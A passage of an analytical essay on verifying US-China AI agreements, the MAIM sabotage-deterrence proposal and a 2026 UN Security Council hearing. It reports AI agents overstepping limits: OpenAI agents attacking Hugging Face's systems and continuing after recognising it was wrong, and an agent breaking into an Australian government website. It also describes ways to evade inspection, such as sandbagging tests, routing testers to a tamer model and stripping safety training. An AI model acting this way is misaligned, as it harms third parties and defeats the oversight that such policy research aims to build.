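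On-chip features give the most complete record of any method in Baker and colleagues' review, but they require a lot of trust in the chip's designer. China would be relying on Nvidia, and the United States on Huawei. Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. If designers agreed on new features, chips with those features would take several years to make up much of the world's supply.

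Network taps avoid part of this problem. A tap is a separate device that records the data passing through the cables between chips. Its parts can be simple enough for older factories to make while experts from both countries watch, and owners can add it to chips they already have. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused effort, though they concede nobody knows how difficult or expensive a large installation would be. A tap records only what crosses it, so a cheater would try to keep forbidden work inside a single server. A rigged tap would also be an excellent spying device, so both sides would need to examine the design.

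Engineers have begun to build this equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with repeated calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has put monitoring devices on H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack them. The team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Both companies stand to gain if governments want this technology, so the attackers' results will be better evidence than either company's assurances. Amodo's one-rack pilot also leaves open whether its method would work in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

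Power meters are a cruder check that reveals very little. Chips use more electricity when they work harder, so inspectors can use the readings to make a rough estimate of a site's total work and compare it with the owner's declaration. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1 percent error could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach MIRI's cap every 29 days. Those chips would need eight years to reach a cap of 10^26 FLOP. A low cap therefore requires much more accurate meters than a high one.

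Inspectors can test a declaration by repeating part of it. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals. The inspectors pick some intervals at random, run the declared code on the declared data, and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy. If a fraction *q* of the intervals is false and they repeat *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false interval is

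1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the record is false, inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting it with 300 checks. If only 0.1 percent is false, they need about 3,000 checks for the same chance. They also need the power readings, because an accurate record of one training run would not reveal a second run that the owner left out.

A determined cheat might still defeat the method. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result, and a cheat could hide changes within the differences inspectors tolerate. Someone might also design data that makes a false record look genuine. Baker and colleagues include tests for catching this in their list of unsolved problems.

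Repeating the work also requires the developer's code, data and model, which the developer wants to protect. Harack and colleagues propose that rival governments jointly build, inspect and guard a neutral data centre. A developer would send its files there in encrypted form, the inspectors would send their tests, and only the results would leave. The principle, according to Lawfare, is that one side can run agreed code on its private data and prove that the result is genuine, while the other side sees only the result.

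This would largely resolve Coe and Vaynman's trade-off if it worked. The building would have to be secure against both American and Chinese intelligence services, each of which would have helped to build it. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted computing "a tall order", and no two rival governments have tried it with frontier models.

### Testing the models

Compute is only a stand-in for what a model can do, so governments may also want to test models directly. They can test a rival's public products without permission, but these tests miss anything the developer keeps private. Baker and colleagues add that such tests show little about how the developer trained the model, and that a dishonest developer might recognise the testers from their questions or internet addresses and connect them to a tamer model.

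Cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from a model, could prevent the model that inspectors tested from being swapped for another. If its string matches that of the model running in the data centre, the two models are identical. But neither commitments nor better security would stop a model from deliberately doing badly on the test, or improve current tests, which measure many important properties poorly.

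Inspectors also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. In a neutral data centre, the developer would let a rival run secret code on its model, which is its most valuable file. It would want to know that the code tests for, say, biological weapons knowledge, and that the results don't contain hidden parts of the model. Harack and colleagues suggest that researchers develop ways to show that a secret test does what its owner claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

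Some Chinese experts support checks of this kind. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Dong favours repeatable tests by third parties and tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.

AI could eventually do some of the inspecting. Scher and Thiergart imagine an AI system, trusted by both sides, that would examine a country's secrets and report only whether the country was complying. They also suggest training models to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. In 2024 they thought a few years of research might achieve this for the models of the time. The Hugging Face incident is a reason for caution, because OpenAI's agents often recognised that their attack was wrong and continued anyway.

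### Relying on people

Employees know things that no instrument can detect, and governments could start asking them without new technology. Baker and colleagues propose confidential programmes through which staff could report violations to inspectors, and interviews in which inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts. Inspectors based permanently at a laboratory, as embedded evaluators are at Anthropic, would hear more than those who visited occasionally. Staff might reveal trade secrets along with violations, so the programmes would have to cover a short list of subjects and keep reports private.

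This works better the more people a cheat needs. If 300 people know about a violation and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the same formula gives a 95 percent chance that at least one will. If only ten people know, the chance is less than 10 percent. Real employees may be much less likely to report a violation, out of loyalty or fear, as was true of most of those in the Soviet biological weapons programme. AI agents may also reduce the number of people who need to know.

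Intelligence agencies already recruit informants, intercept messages and break into computers, which requires neither a treaty nor the other side's consent. But a government that learns of a violation from a spy may be unable to show its evidence, so other countries would have to take its word.

Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each layer had a 50 percent chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, the six together would catch 98 percent of violations. In practice their failures would be linked, because a government that wants to cheat may control the data centres, the employees and the inspectors' visas. Using several methods is still much safer than relying on one, especially if some work without that government's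 help.

### What governments could verify, and what they could not

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 how well governments could verify different kinds of agreement, immediately and after five years of serious effort:

| Agreement | Immediately | After five years' work |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share chips or knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
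| Detect and respond to emergencies in data centres | No | Maybe |
| Regulate the work done in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "no" for data centres seems to conflict with Scher and Thiergart's view that inspections could start at once, but the difference is mostly about secrecy. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet, so if a country let inspectors look at everything, they could learn a lot today. Harack and colleagues assume that countries will want to keep their secrets, which seems more realistic for the United States and China.

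Large training runs are the easiest to detect. They need thousands of chips for months, a lot of electricity and a large staff, so anyone hiding one would have to defeat several detection methods at once. Baker and colleagues designed their whole system for activity on this scale. A run on 3,000 chips for three months uses about 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times MIRI's cap. A cap high enough for these methods to verify comfortably would therefore permit models trained with far more compute than MIRI would allow.

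Smaller runs can go undetected because they fall within the margin of error of power meters and random samples. Baker and colleagues see some advantage in leaving these runs unchecked, since it limits what governments can monitor.

Running a finished model is harder to police than training one, because a few servers may be enough. Baker and colleagues think only two of the six layers, on-chip features and network taps, might cover such small-scale use. Chips could keep a model encrypted so that it ran only on other monitored chips. This protection would fail if anyone stole an unencrypted copy, and it cannot work for open-weight models.

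A speed limit on automated research is hard to enforce even in declared data centres, because the research can look like ordinary customer use. Amodo suggests that a company could prove that its internal research uses a particular model version that has passed agreed tests. Such proof would help enforce a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop its successor, though it would not show how fast the research was going.

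Research ideas leave no physical trace until someone tries them on a computer, so inspectors would mostly depend on interviews and informants.

Secret military sites are hard to check for political as well as technical reasons. Armies will want to use AI for secret work, and a government could set chips aside for them before an agreement starts. Harack and colleagues want researchers to study data centres in shipping containers, which inspectors could examine and monitor while the army moved them to undisclosed locations. This might reassure a rival about the chips in the containers, but not about any chips missing from the records.

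Most of the better verification methods are some years away, even with a serious effort. An agreement made in time to prevent the botnet that Amodei fears would have to rely on chip records, inspections, interviews and spying. These methods might detect a large new data centre or a big training run, but they could not confirm that Chinese and American companies were automating research at the same pace.

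### What American and Chinese experts have proposed

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's planned visit to Washington, Brookings published *Advancing human control of military AI*, in which an American and a Chinese expert each propose limits on how their countries' armed forces use AI. The two experts, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, belong to a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

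The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Sisson and Jiang. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to decide on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words for different degrees of automation. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

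These rules concern how AI is used, so the methods for checking training runs would help little. If AI attacked a power grid, investigators might recover the software, but they would struggle to prove whether a person had approved the attack. The attacker's government could use a hotline to deny approving it, but the other government would have to decide whether to believe the denial. The proposals' value is that they would give both sides time to ask before they retaliate, provided someone answers. The Straits Times notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023.

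In November, a group of Chinese, American and other researchers addressed verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They argue that governments should turn broad goals into specific claims that someone can check, and they sort the methods into oversight, proof and infrastructure. They do not present any system as ready, and say that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry.

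Joint research of this kind may be the most useful step available now, because neither country is likely to trust a device that only the other has designed. American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods for estimating the size of a blast. Two years later, the United States and the Soviet Union ratified a treaty they had signed in 1974 to limit underground tests. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends using the official AI dialogue with China to begin preparing verification measures.

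## Deterrence in place of a treaty: the plan of Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks

All the international agreements discussed so far need the consent of the governments they would restrain. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that one government could start on its own. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that great powers will threaten to sabotage any foreign AI project that could give its owner lasting dominance. It recommends that governments manage these threats to discourage a race to superintelligence without starting a war.

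Schmidt ran Google from 2001 to 2011. Wang headed Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and the American military, and left for Meta three months after the paper came out. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose one-sentence warning about extinction Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed in 2023. ChinaTalk's *Superintelligence Strategy with Dan Hendrycks* also lists him as an adviser to xAI and Scale AI. Schmidt has founded a company that makes military drones, and the paper advises the United States to secure its supply of drones. However, the central proposal would do little to help the AI industry, since it would make data centres targets.

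Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because nobody could check that a rival had stopped. They also oppose a Manhattan Project-style American crash programme, which a commission set up by Congress recommended in November 2024. They expect that China would notice such a programme and respond.

### The three parts of the plan

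The best-known part of the plan is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a government that saw a rival nearing superintelligence would disrupt the project before it was finished. It might begin with covert interference, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally attack data centres physically or threaten other assets. Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks want governments to explain these escalating responses in advance and to build data centres far from cities. They also want rivals to be able to see enough of what happens inside the data centres to tell ordinary AI services from a bid for dominance.

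The second part of the plan is non-proliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states, much as governments guard uranium and nerve agents. Governments would track advanced chips, and companies would protect model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft and build safeguards into the models. China and the United States could cooperate on this while threatening each other, as Washington and Moscow did when they negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Open-weight models are the obvious gap, because terrorists can download them.

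The third part, competitiveness, would keep the United States from falling behind. It includes attracting foreign researchers and making more advanced chips at home, in case a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply.

The first two parts conflict, because security good enough to keep every thief away from a model would also keep out the foreign spies on whom deterrence relies. Delaney argues in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a review of the debate, that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals would then see less and might resort to bombs instead of cyberattacks. Companies could aim to stop criminals but not great powers, though that would leave their models exposed to any state with good enough spies.

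### The argument for deterrence

The case for MAIM rests on six premises:

1. Sole control of superintelligence would let a state dominate its rivals, and losing control of it could endanger everyone.
2. Rivals could see such a project coming in time to act.
3. Both sides would know roughly what would provoke an attack.
4. Sabotage could stop or seriously delay the project.
5. The racing state would believe the threat and hold back.
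6. If sabotage did take place, it would not grow into a general war.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the first premise at length. They argue that a state with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could develop new weapons much faster than anyone else, and might even find a way to neutralise its rivals' nuclear forces. An American promise to use such power peacefully would not reassure Russia. They think the most likely route to such power is an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs without human researchers. Even allies would have reason to fear this, because people might lose control of the resulting AI.

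Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubted that one country could pull so far ahead when the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, instead argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, and that discoveries will still need years of testing and manufacturing before they yield an advantage.

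Deterrence depends more on what governments believe than on whether they are right. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power to an American superintelligence. But Mazarr finds in the current evidence that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which the spread of AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. A government with that view has no reason to risk a war over a foreign laboratory.

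### Seeing a project in time

Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) appeared in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold objects that although a large data centre is easy to find, a satellite cannot show whether AI agents inside have taken over the research. He also warns that a sudden jump in capability could catch a rival off guard.

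Events in 2026 strengthen his objection. OpenAI was slow to notice what its own agents were doing, and METR, even with internal data, could only roughly estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make the same estimate with less access and much more at stake.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state can get in. Their answer is stronger than it may seem, because a well-placed informant could report a decision to hand all research over to AI without having to measure the pace of research. Such a decision would involve managers, engineers and a great many chips. An informant would be much less useful if the handover happened gradually, without any such decision.

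Timing is also in dispute. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who later helped write the MIRI draft treaty, takes seriously the possibility that a recursion could finish before anyone could identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months to years. If they are right, a government would have time for the lower rungs of the ladder. But it would have to prepare its attack in advance, and a rival that discovered the preparations might mistake them for the attack itself.

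### Where the red line lies

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the red line at a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without human help. Abecassis objects that a state could approach that line in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's index of automated research is consistent with his objection, because no single day will mark the change from Claude's present share of the work to full automation.

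A model's intended purpose does not help to draw the line either. Abecassis points out that a model built to be the best programmer will probably also be better at AI research, and that developers often cannot predict how good it will be.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested the threat by taking down the power grid. Courts also enforce laws that require "reasonable" behaviour. If talks failed to make the line clear, a mild act of sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

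The power-grid example is weaker than it looks. An attack on a grid is a distinct act that any government can avoid committing, but companies already automate some of their research and automate a little more each month. A government that wanted to comply would need to know how much is too much. Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Seven months later, the MIRI draft treaty drew an earlier line by capping training compute. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that governments may need earlier lines, and say their proposed inspections would help enforce them.

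### What sabotage could achieve

The case that sabotage is physically feasible is fairly good. Hendrycks and Khoja note that frontier development depends on data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and on chip supply chains that a great power could block for months or years. Protecting them would take time and money that a state racing to develop AI would rather spend on research. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* notes that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres and knocked some American military systems offline.

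Abecassis thinks sabotage would mostly cause delay, because developers could go back to the last uncorrupted copy of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. If an attack destroyed 11 percent of the chips before a 100-day training run, the run would take about 112 days on the remaining chips. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

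A delay may be too little when the prize is so large. Suppose that sabotage stops a project with probability *s*, that success would bring a gain *G*, and that failure would cost *L*. On average, racing beats staying out unless

*s* > *G* / (*G* + *L*).

If the gain is nine times the loss, sabotage must succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter a leader. A cautious leader might give up at lower odds of successful sabotage, which Abecassis counts in the plan's favour. But leaders who believed that superintelligence meant permanent security would value the gain very highly. The other side could then deter them only by increasing the loss, with threats against things unrelated to AI. Abecassis considers such punishment much more dangerous than blocking the project.

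Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) go further in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, arguing that a state which stops voluntarily loses its programme just as surely as one whose programme a rival destroys, so it might as well risk continuing. This overstates the problem, because a state that held back from a recursion could keep its data centres and the rest of its AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja add that MAIM would still be useful against a state determined to race, because that state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose slower, safer methods to avoid attack.

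Sabotage also has to happen before a model is finished. After that, its owner can copy it to many places, and a raid on the data centre that trained it would leave those copies intact. Mazarr warns that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could then prevent the strike.

### Whether anyone would believe the threat

The closest precedent is discouraging. In 1963 and 1964 American officials studied ways to stop China from getting the bomb, including air strikes. They also sounded out the Soviet Union, which showed no interest. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first nuclear weapon a month later. The United States held back even though it had foreseen the danger, had overwhelming force and faced a country with no nuclear weapons.

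Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which included strikes. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while China and the United States both have them. Critics at RAND conclude that the threat is not credible because, by their account, neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

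The plan faces a trade-off between how credible a threat is and how much damage it would do. A rival would readily believe a threat of cyberattack, because states carry out such attacks all the time, but it could probably recover from one. Missile strikes would do far more damage, so a rival may doubt that anyone would order them against a nuclear power. A range of escalating responses helps only if a government can show, by using the milder ones, that it would also use the more severe ones.

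Delaney estimates a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected to lose its power, would delay American AI by at least six months. He gives a further 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. Together with the first estimate, this makes

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25,

or about a one-in-four chance that MAIM dynamics slow AI development by six months or more. The figures are personal judgements, and he treats them as largely independent although he notes that China would be less willing to attack if it expected a strong response. They do suggest that a government should not count on deterrence to slow anyone down.

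Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. One sign of this in Washington is a September 2026 report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official at the Center for a New American Security, on what the United States could do if China reached human-level AI first. TechRadar reports that his options range from sabotage and cyberattacks to bombing data centres, which he calls the most dangerous option. He suggests that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the Bulgarian news report *Съветник на Обама* (Dir.bg), he does not examine how China would respond to the bombing.

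### Whether escalation would stop

Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity and end up in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even small error rates add up. Suppose both governments review the other's progress every month, and each review has a 1 percent chance of wrongly finding that the rival has crossed the line. Over five years the chance of at least one false alarm is

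1 − 0.99^120 ≈ 70 percent.

Accidents would make this worse, because a government that expected sabotage could easily mistake an event like the July takeover of OpenAI's research cluster for a foreign attack. A government that blames the wrong country for sabotage may retaliate against it. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not require anyone to identify the saboteur, because a project can be disrupted either way. They are right about the disruption, but the risk of mistaken retaliation remains.

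Mazarr thinks the plan reverses what kept the nuclear peace, because under MAIM, states would leave their AI projects open to a first strike. The United States and the Soviet Union also chose to be vulnerable in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, when they agreed to leave most of their territory undefended against missiles. But that treaty left cities exposed and retaliatory forces safe, which made striking first pointless. A vulnerable data centre gives a rival a reason to strike first, especially if it fears that it will soon lose the chance.

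Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt governments to attack even without a written strategy, and that clear warnings and limited first steps would make a war by mistake less likely. They are right that the temptation exists without the plan, but that is not a reason for governments to announce a readiness to attack. The announcement could convince a rival that it needs hidden and heavily defended projects. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq moved its nuclear weapons work into a much larger secret programme.

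### From threats to agreed limits

Like arms control, MAIM needs a limit, information about rivals and a response to violations. Hendrycks and Khoja write that its simplest form needs no treaty, while its more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They hope that threats will give governments a reason to accept AI-assisted inspections of data centres and checks on where chips are. These measures could gradually replace spying and sabotage. They see MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until something more reliable exists.

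Abecassis finds this circular. The threat is supposed to make a rival accept inspections, but without inspections a government cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Ordinary spying might be enough to get started, as it was for the first missile agreements, though missiles were much easier to see. Otherwise a government would have to threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or assets unrelated to AI, and its rival would have good reason to treat that as blackmail.

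The MIRI treaty also allows attacks on data centres as a last resort, so the two plans differ less in whether they allow force than in what must happen first. Under the treaty, governments would agree on a measurable cap and a complaints procedure before anyone could attack, whereas under MAIM each government would at first decide for itself whether an attack was justified. That makes MAIM easier to start but also much easier to get wrong. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about how states will behave, their argument also counts against Amodei's wish to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible, because a growing lead would provoke sabotage.

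Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the consultancy Gladstone AI, propose preparing the means of enforcement now and negotiating later. In an October 2026 interview, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (Shapira), they predict that a deadly AI accident will push Trump and Xi into a direct deal. They call a treaty a non-starter because the Senate would have to ratify it. Ratification is a real obstacle, but the 1972 limit on missile launchers avoided it by taking effect as an interim agreement, which Congress approved by ordinary majorities.

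### Alternatives from RAND, and the authors in 2026

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He would combine that promise with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind and, above all, protection for power grids, computer networks and data centres so that no sudden attack could succeed. Hardening data centres is close to the opposite of what MAIM requires. It should reduce the fear of a first strike, but it would also make a secret bid for superintelligence harder to stop, which matters a great deal if Mazarr is wrong that AI progress will be gradual.

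His co-author Karl Mueller has developed a similar idea. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) concentrates on avoiding disaster however the race unfolds, rather than on winning or slowing it. Another RAND strategy, which the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark summarises in *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), would keep more options open. It includes building technology to verify possible agreements, which would be useful under both MAIM and a treaty.

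It is unclear whether Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks still hold the position they took in 2025. Hendrycks defended it that September in a reply written with Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, but Schmidt and Wang did not sign it. A year later, in *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) wrote about a different danger, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

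Schmidt has become more doubtful about one of the plan's tools, limiting China's access to chips. In a 2026 talk quoted in the meaninginhistory blog post *AI Could Be Dangerous, So It's Best To Give Total Control*, he said these limits, which he had strongly supported, were "largely beginning to not work". He estimated that China was within six months of the United States, whereas a year earlier he had estimated one to two years. He also worried that China was spreading its models worldwide as open source, outside American control. A smaller gap makes a lasting monopoly less likely, unless recursive self-improvement widens it again. But if capable Chinese models are free to download, tracking chips and guarding American weights will do much less to keep dangerous AI from terrorists.

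## The UN Security Council hearing of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic took their requests to the UN Security Council, the only international body that can issue orders to every government. France, which held the council's rotating presidency that month, called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The council had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. But this was its first meeting specifically about the dangers of increasingly capable systems, including a loss of human control, according to Joris de Mooij's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026).

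The council deals with threats to peace, and France argued that AI belonged there because it makes expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to get, for harmful as well as peaceful purposes. The same day, Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website in June and opened files that were not public, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

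### What the speakers asked for

Amodei, who spoke by video, asked for agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify what models can do, and international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The weapons ban and the common tests are the two easiest agreements in his September essay. The speed limit, which he expected to be very difficult, is not among these requests. Leaving it out was realistic because China has a veto on the Council, and dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) reports that he wanted "narrow" agreements that every member state could support.

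Altman spoke mainly about who should decide. He said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" and that governments accountable to their people should shape them. He asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). These requests are close to the standards OpenAI had proposed two days earlier and very different from the inspectorate Altman wanted in 2023. He did not solve the problem that some governments whose agreement he needs, notably China's, do not answer to voters.

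Both men promised to slow down if safety required it, and Altman said OpenAI had done so before. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models since calling for a slower pace about a week earlier. The companies may have considered these models safe, in which case releasing them did not break the promise, but the governments in the room had only the companies' word about the models' safety.

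Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, asked for more than either executive. He called for governments to license frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The fourth speaker, Hugging Face head Clément Delangue, agreed that the world needed stronger standards for monitoring AI and disclosing incidents, but thought that frightening people would lead to poor decisions.

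### The American case for national rules

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, answered for the United States, which he said "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control for superintelligence", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that American government documents should use the new word because "artificial" made the technology sound fake.

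Kratsios gave two main reasons. The first was competence. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, and he wanted international bodies to share good practice so that each country could build its own expertise. The second was legitimacy. He said Americans' elected representatives would regulate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. He pointed to what Washington had already done at home, such as testing new models with the leading laboratories and setting up clearinghouses to coordinate repairs to software flaws. He had already taken this position in February, when he warned in India against "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control", according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

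The argument about competence is somewhat persuasive. Few governments can test a frontier model, and an international inspectorate would have to recruit from the same small group of experts, many of whom work for the companies. The argument about legitimacy is weaker, because AI agents cross borders. Australia's parliament cannot supervise a test that OpenAI runs in the United States. Congress could, but the United States relied mostly on voluntary rules while Kratsios was recommending national rules to other countries.

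### China, Russia and free choice of technology

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology, and urged governments to promote open-source models. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him attacking a "petty us-versus-them clique in the tech sector", a complaint that fits both American chip controls and the plans for a club of democracies. He warned that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards, and said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

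So China supports rules about what AI does but opposes rules about who may have it. This suits Chinese developers, whose open-weight models gain users wherever governments don't restrict the choice of models. But China has also made at least one specific proposal, which is close to part of what Amodei wanted. In a position paper for UN talks on cybersecurity in July, it asked for a global standard for testing large AI models and grading their cybersecurity risk, according to Global Times' *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026).

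Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, took a position closer to the American one. He said that humans must keep control of AI but that each state should decide its own controls, and that talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus, according to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Two permanent members would therefore have objected to a global regulator even if China had supported it.

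### Britain and France

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the council that it could not ignore the executives' warning because "they are right". The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets out his three priorities: rigorous testing of frontier models, enough access for governments to see what companies are doing, and stronger defences, because people may misuse AI even if every model has been tested. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use the position to work towards a single set of global principles and standards.

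The prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for these talks, but he did not join an initiative led by Norway and Finland to draw up global rules, which more than 20 countries support, including Germany, Canada and Ireland. In *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, Hughes quotes a former cabinet minister, Darren Jones, on a possible reason: Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models, so the government wants to stay in step with Washington. That access gives Britain more expertise than most countries, but Beijing may doubt that a broker who depends on American goodwill is neutral. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block an agreement there too.

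Barrot made the more ambitious proposal. He said that AI capabilities should not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them. He was endorsing pacing in principle, but he named no rate. He wanted governments to write the rules within the UN and set up a global system of governance. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the world had to regulate the atom then to get the benefits and avoid the worst.

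### Models that nobody can recall

Delangue's testimony raised a difficulty for every proposal under discussion. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, people worldwide may have copies of the files, and the developer cannot switch them off, correct them or see what anyone does with them. A government could order a website to remove the files, but it could not retrieve copies already downloaded. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues stripped the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

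Yet Hugging Face had relied on such a model in July. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions against the company's systems, and when its staff asked closed frontier models for help, the safeguards got in the way because they could not tell defenders from attackers. Someone investigating a break-in has to show the model hostile code and ask how it works, and an attacker might ask the same thing. The staff turned to Nvidia's version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). Delangue concluded that the biggest risk was "asymmetry" in access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

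Delangue has an interest in this conclusion because Hugging Face makes its money from open models, but his evidence is unusually direct. It shows that some defenders need a model they control themselves, but not that developers should publish every model. Open models generally trail the best closed models, and his team would have been just as well equipped under a rule against publishing anything stronger than GLM 5.2. Companies with closed models could also vet security staff in advance and relax the safeguards for them, though a small firm under attack might not have been vetted.

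The argument also works better for hacking than for biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often repair it within days, so giving attackers and defenders the same tool may leave the defenders better off. But if a published model helped a terrorist design a pathogen, a biologist with the same model would still need months to develop and distribute a vaccine.

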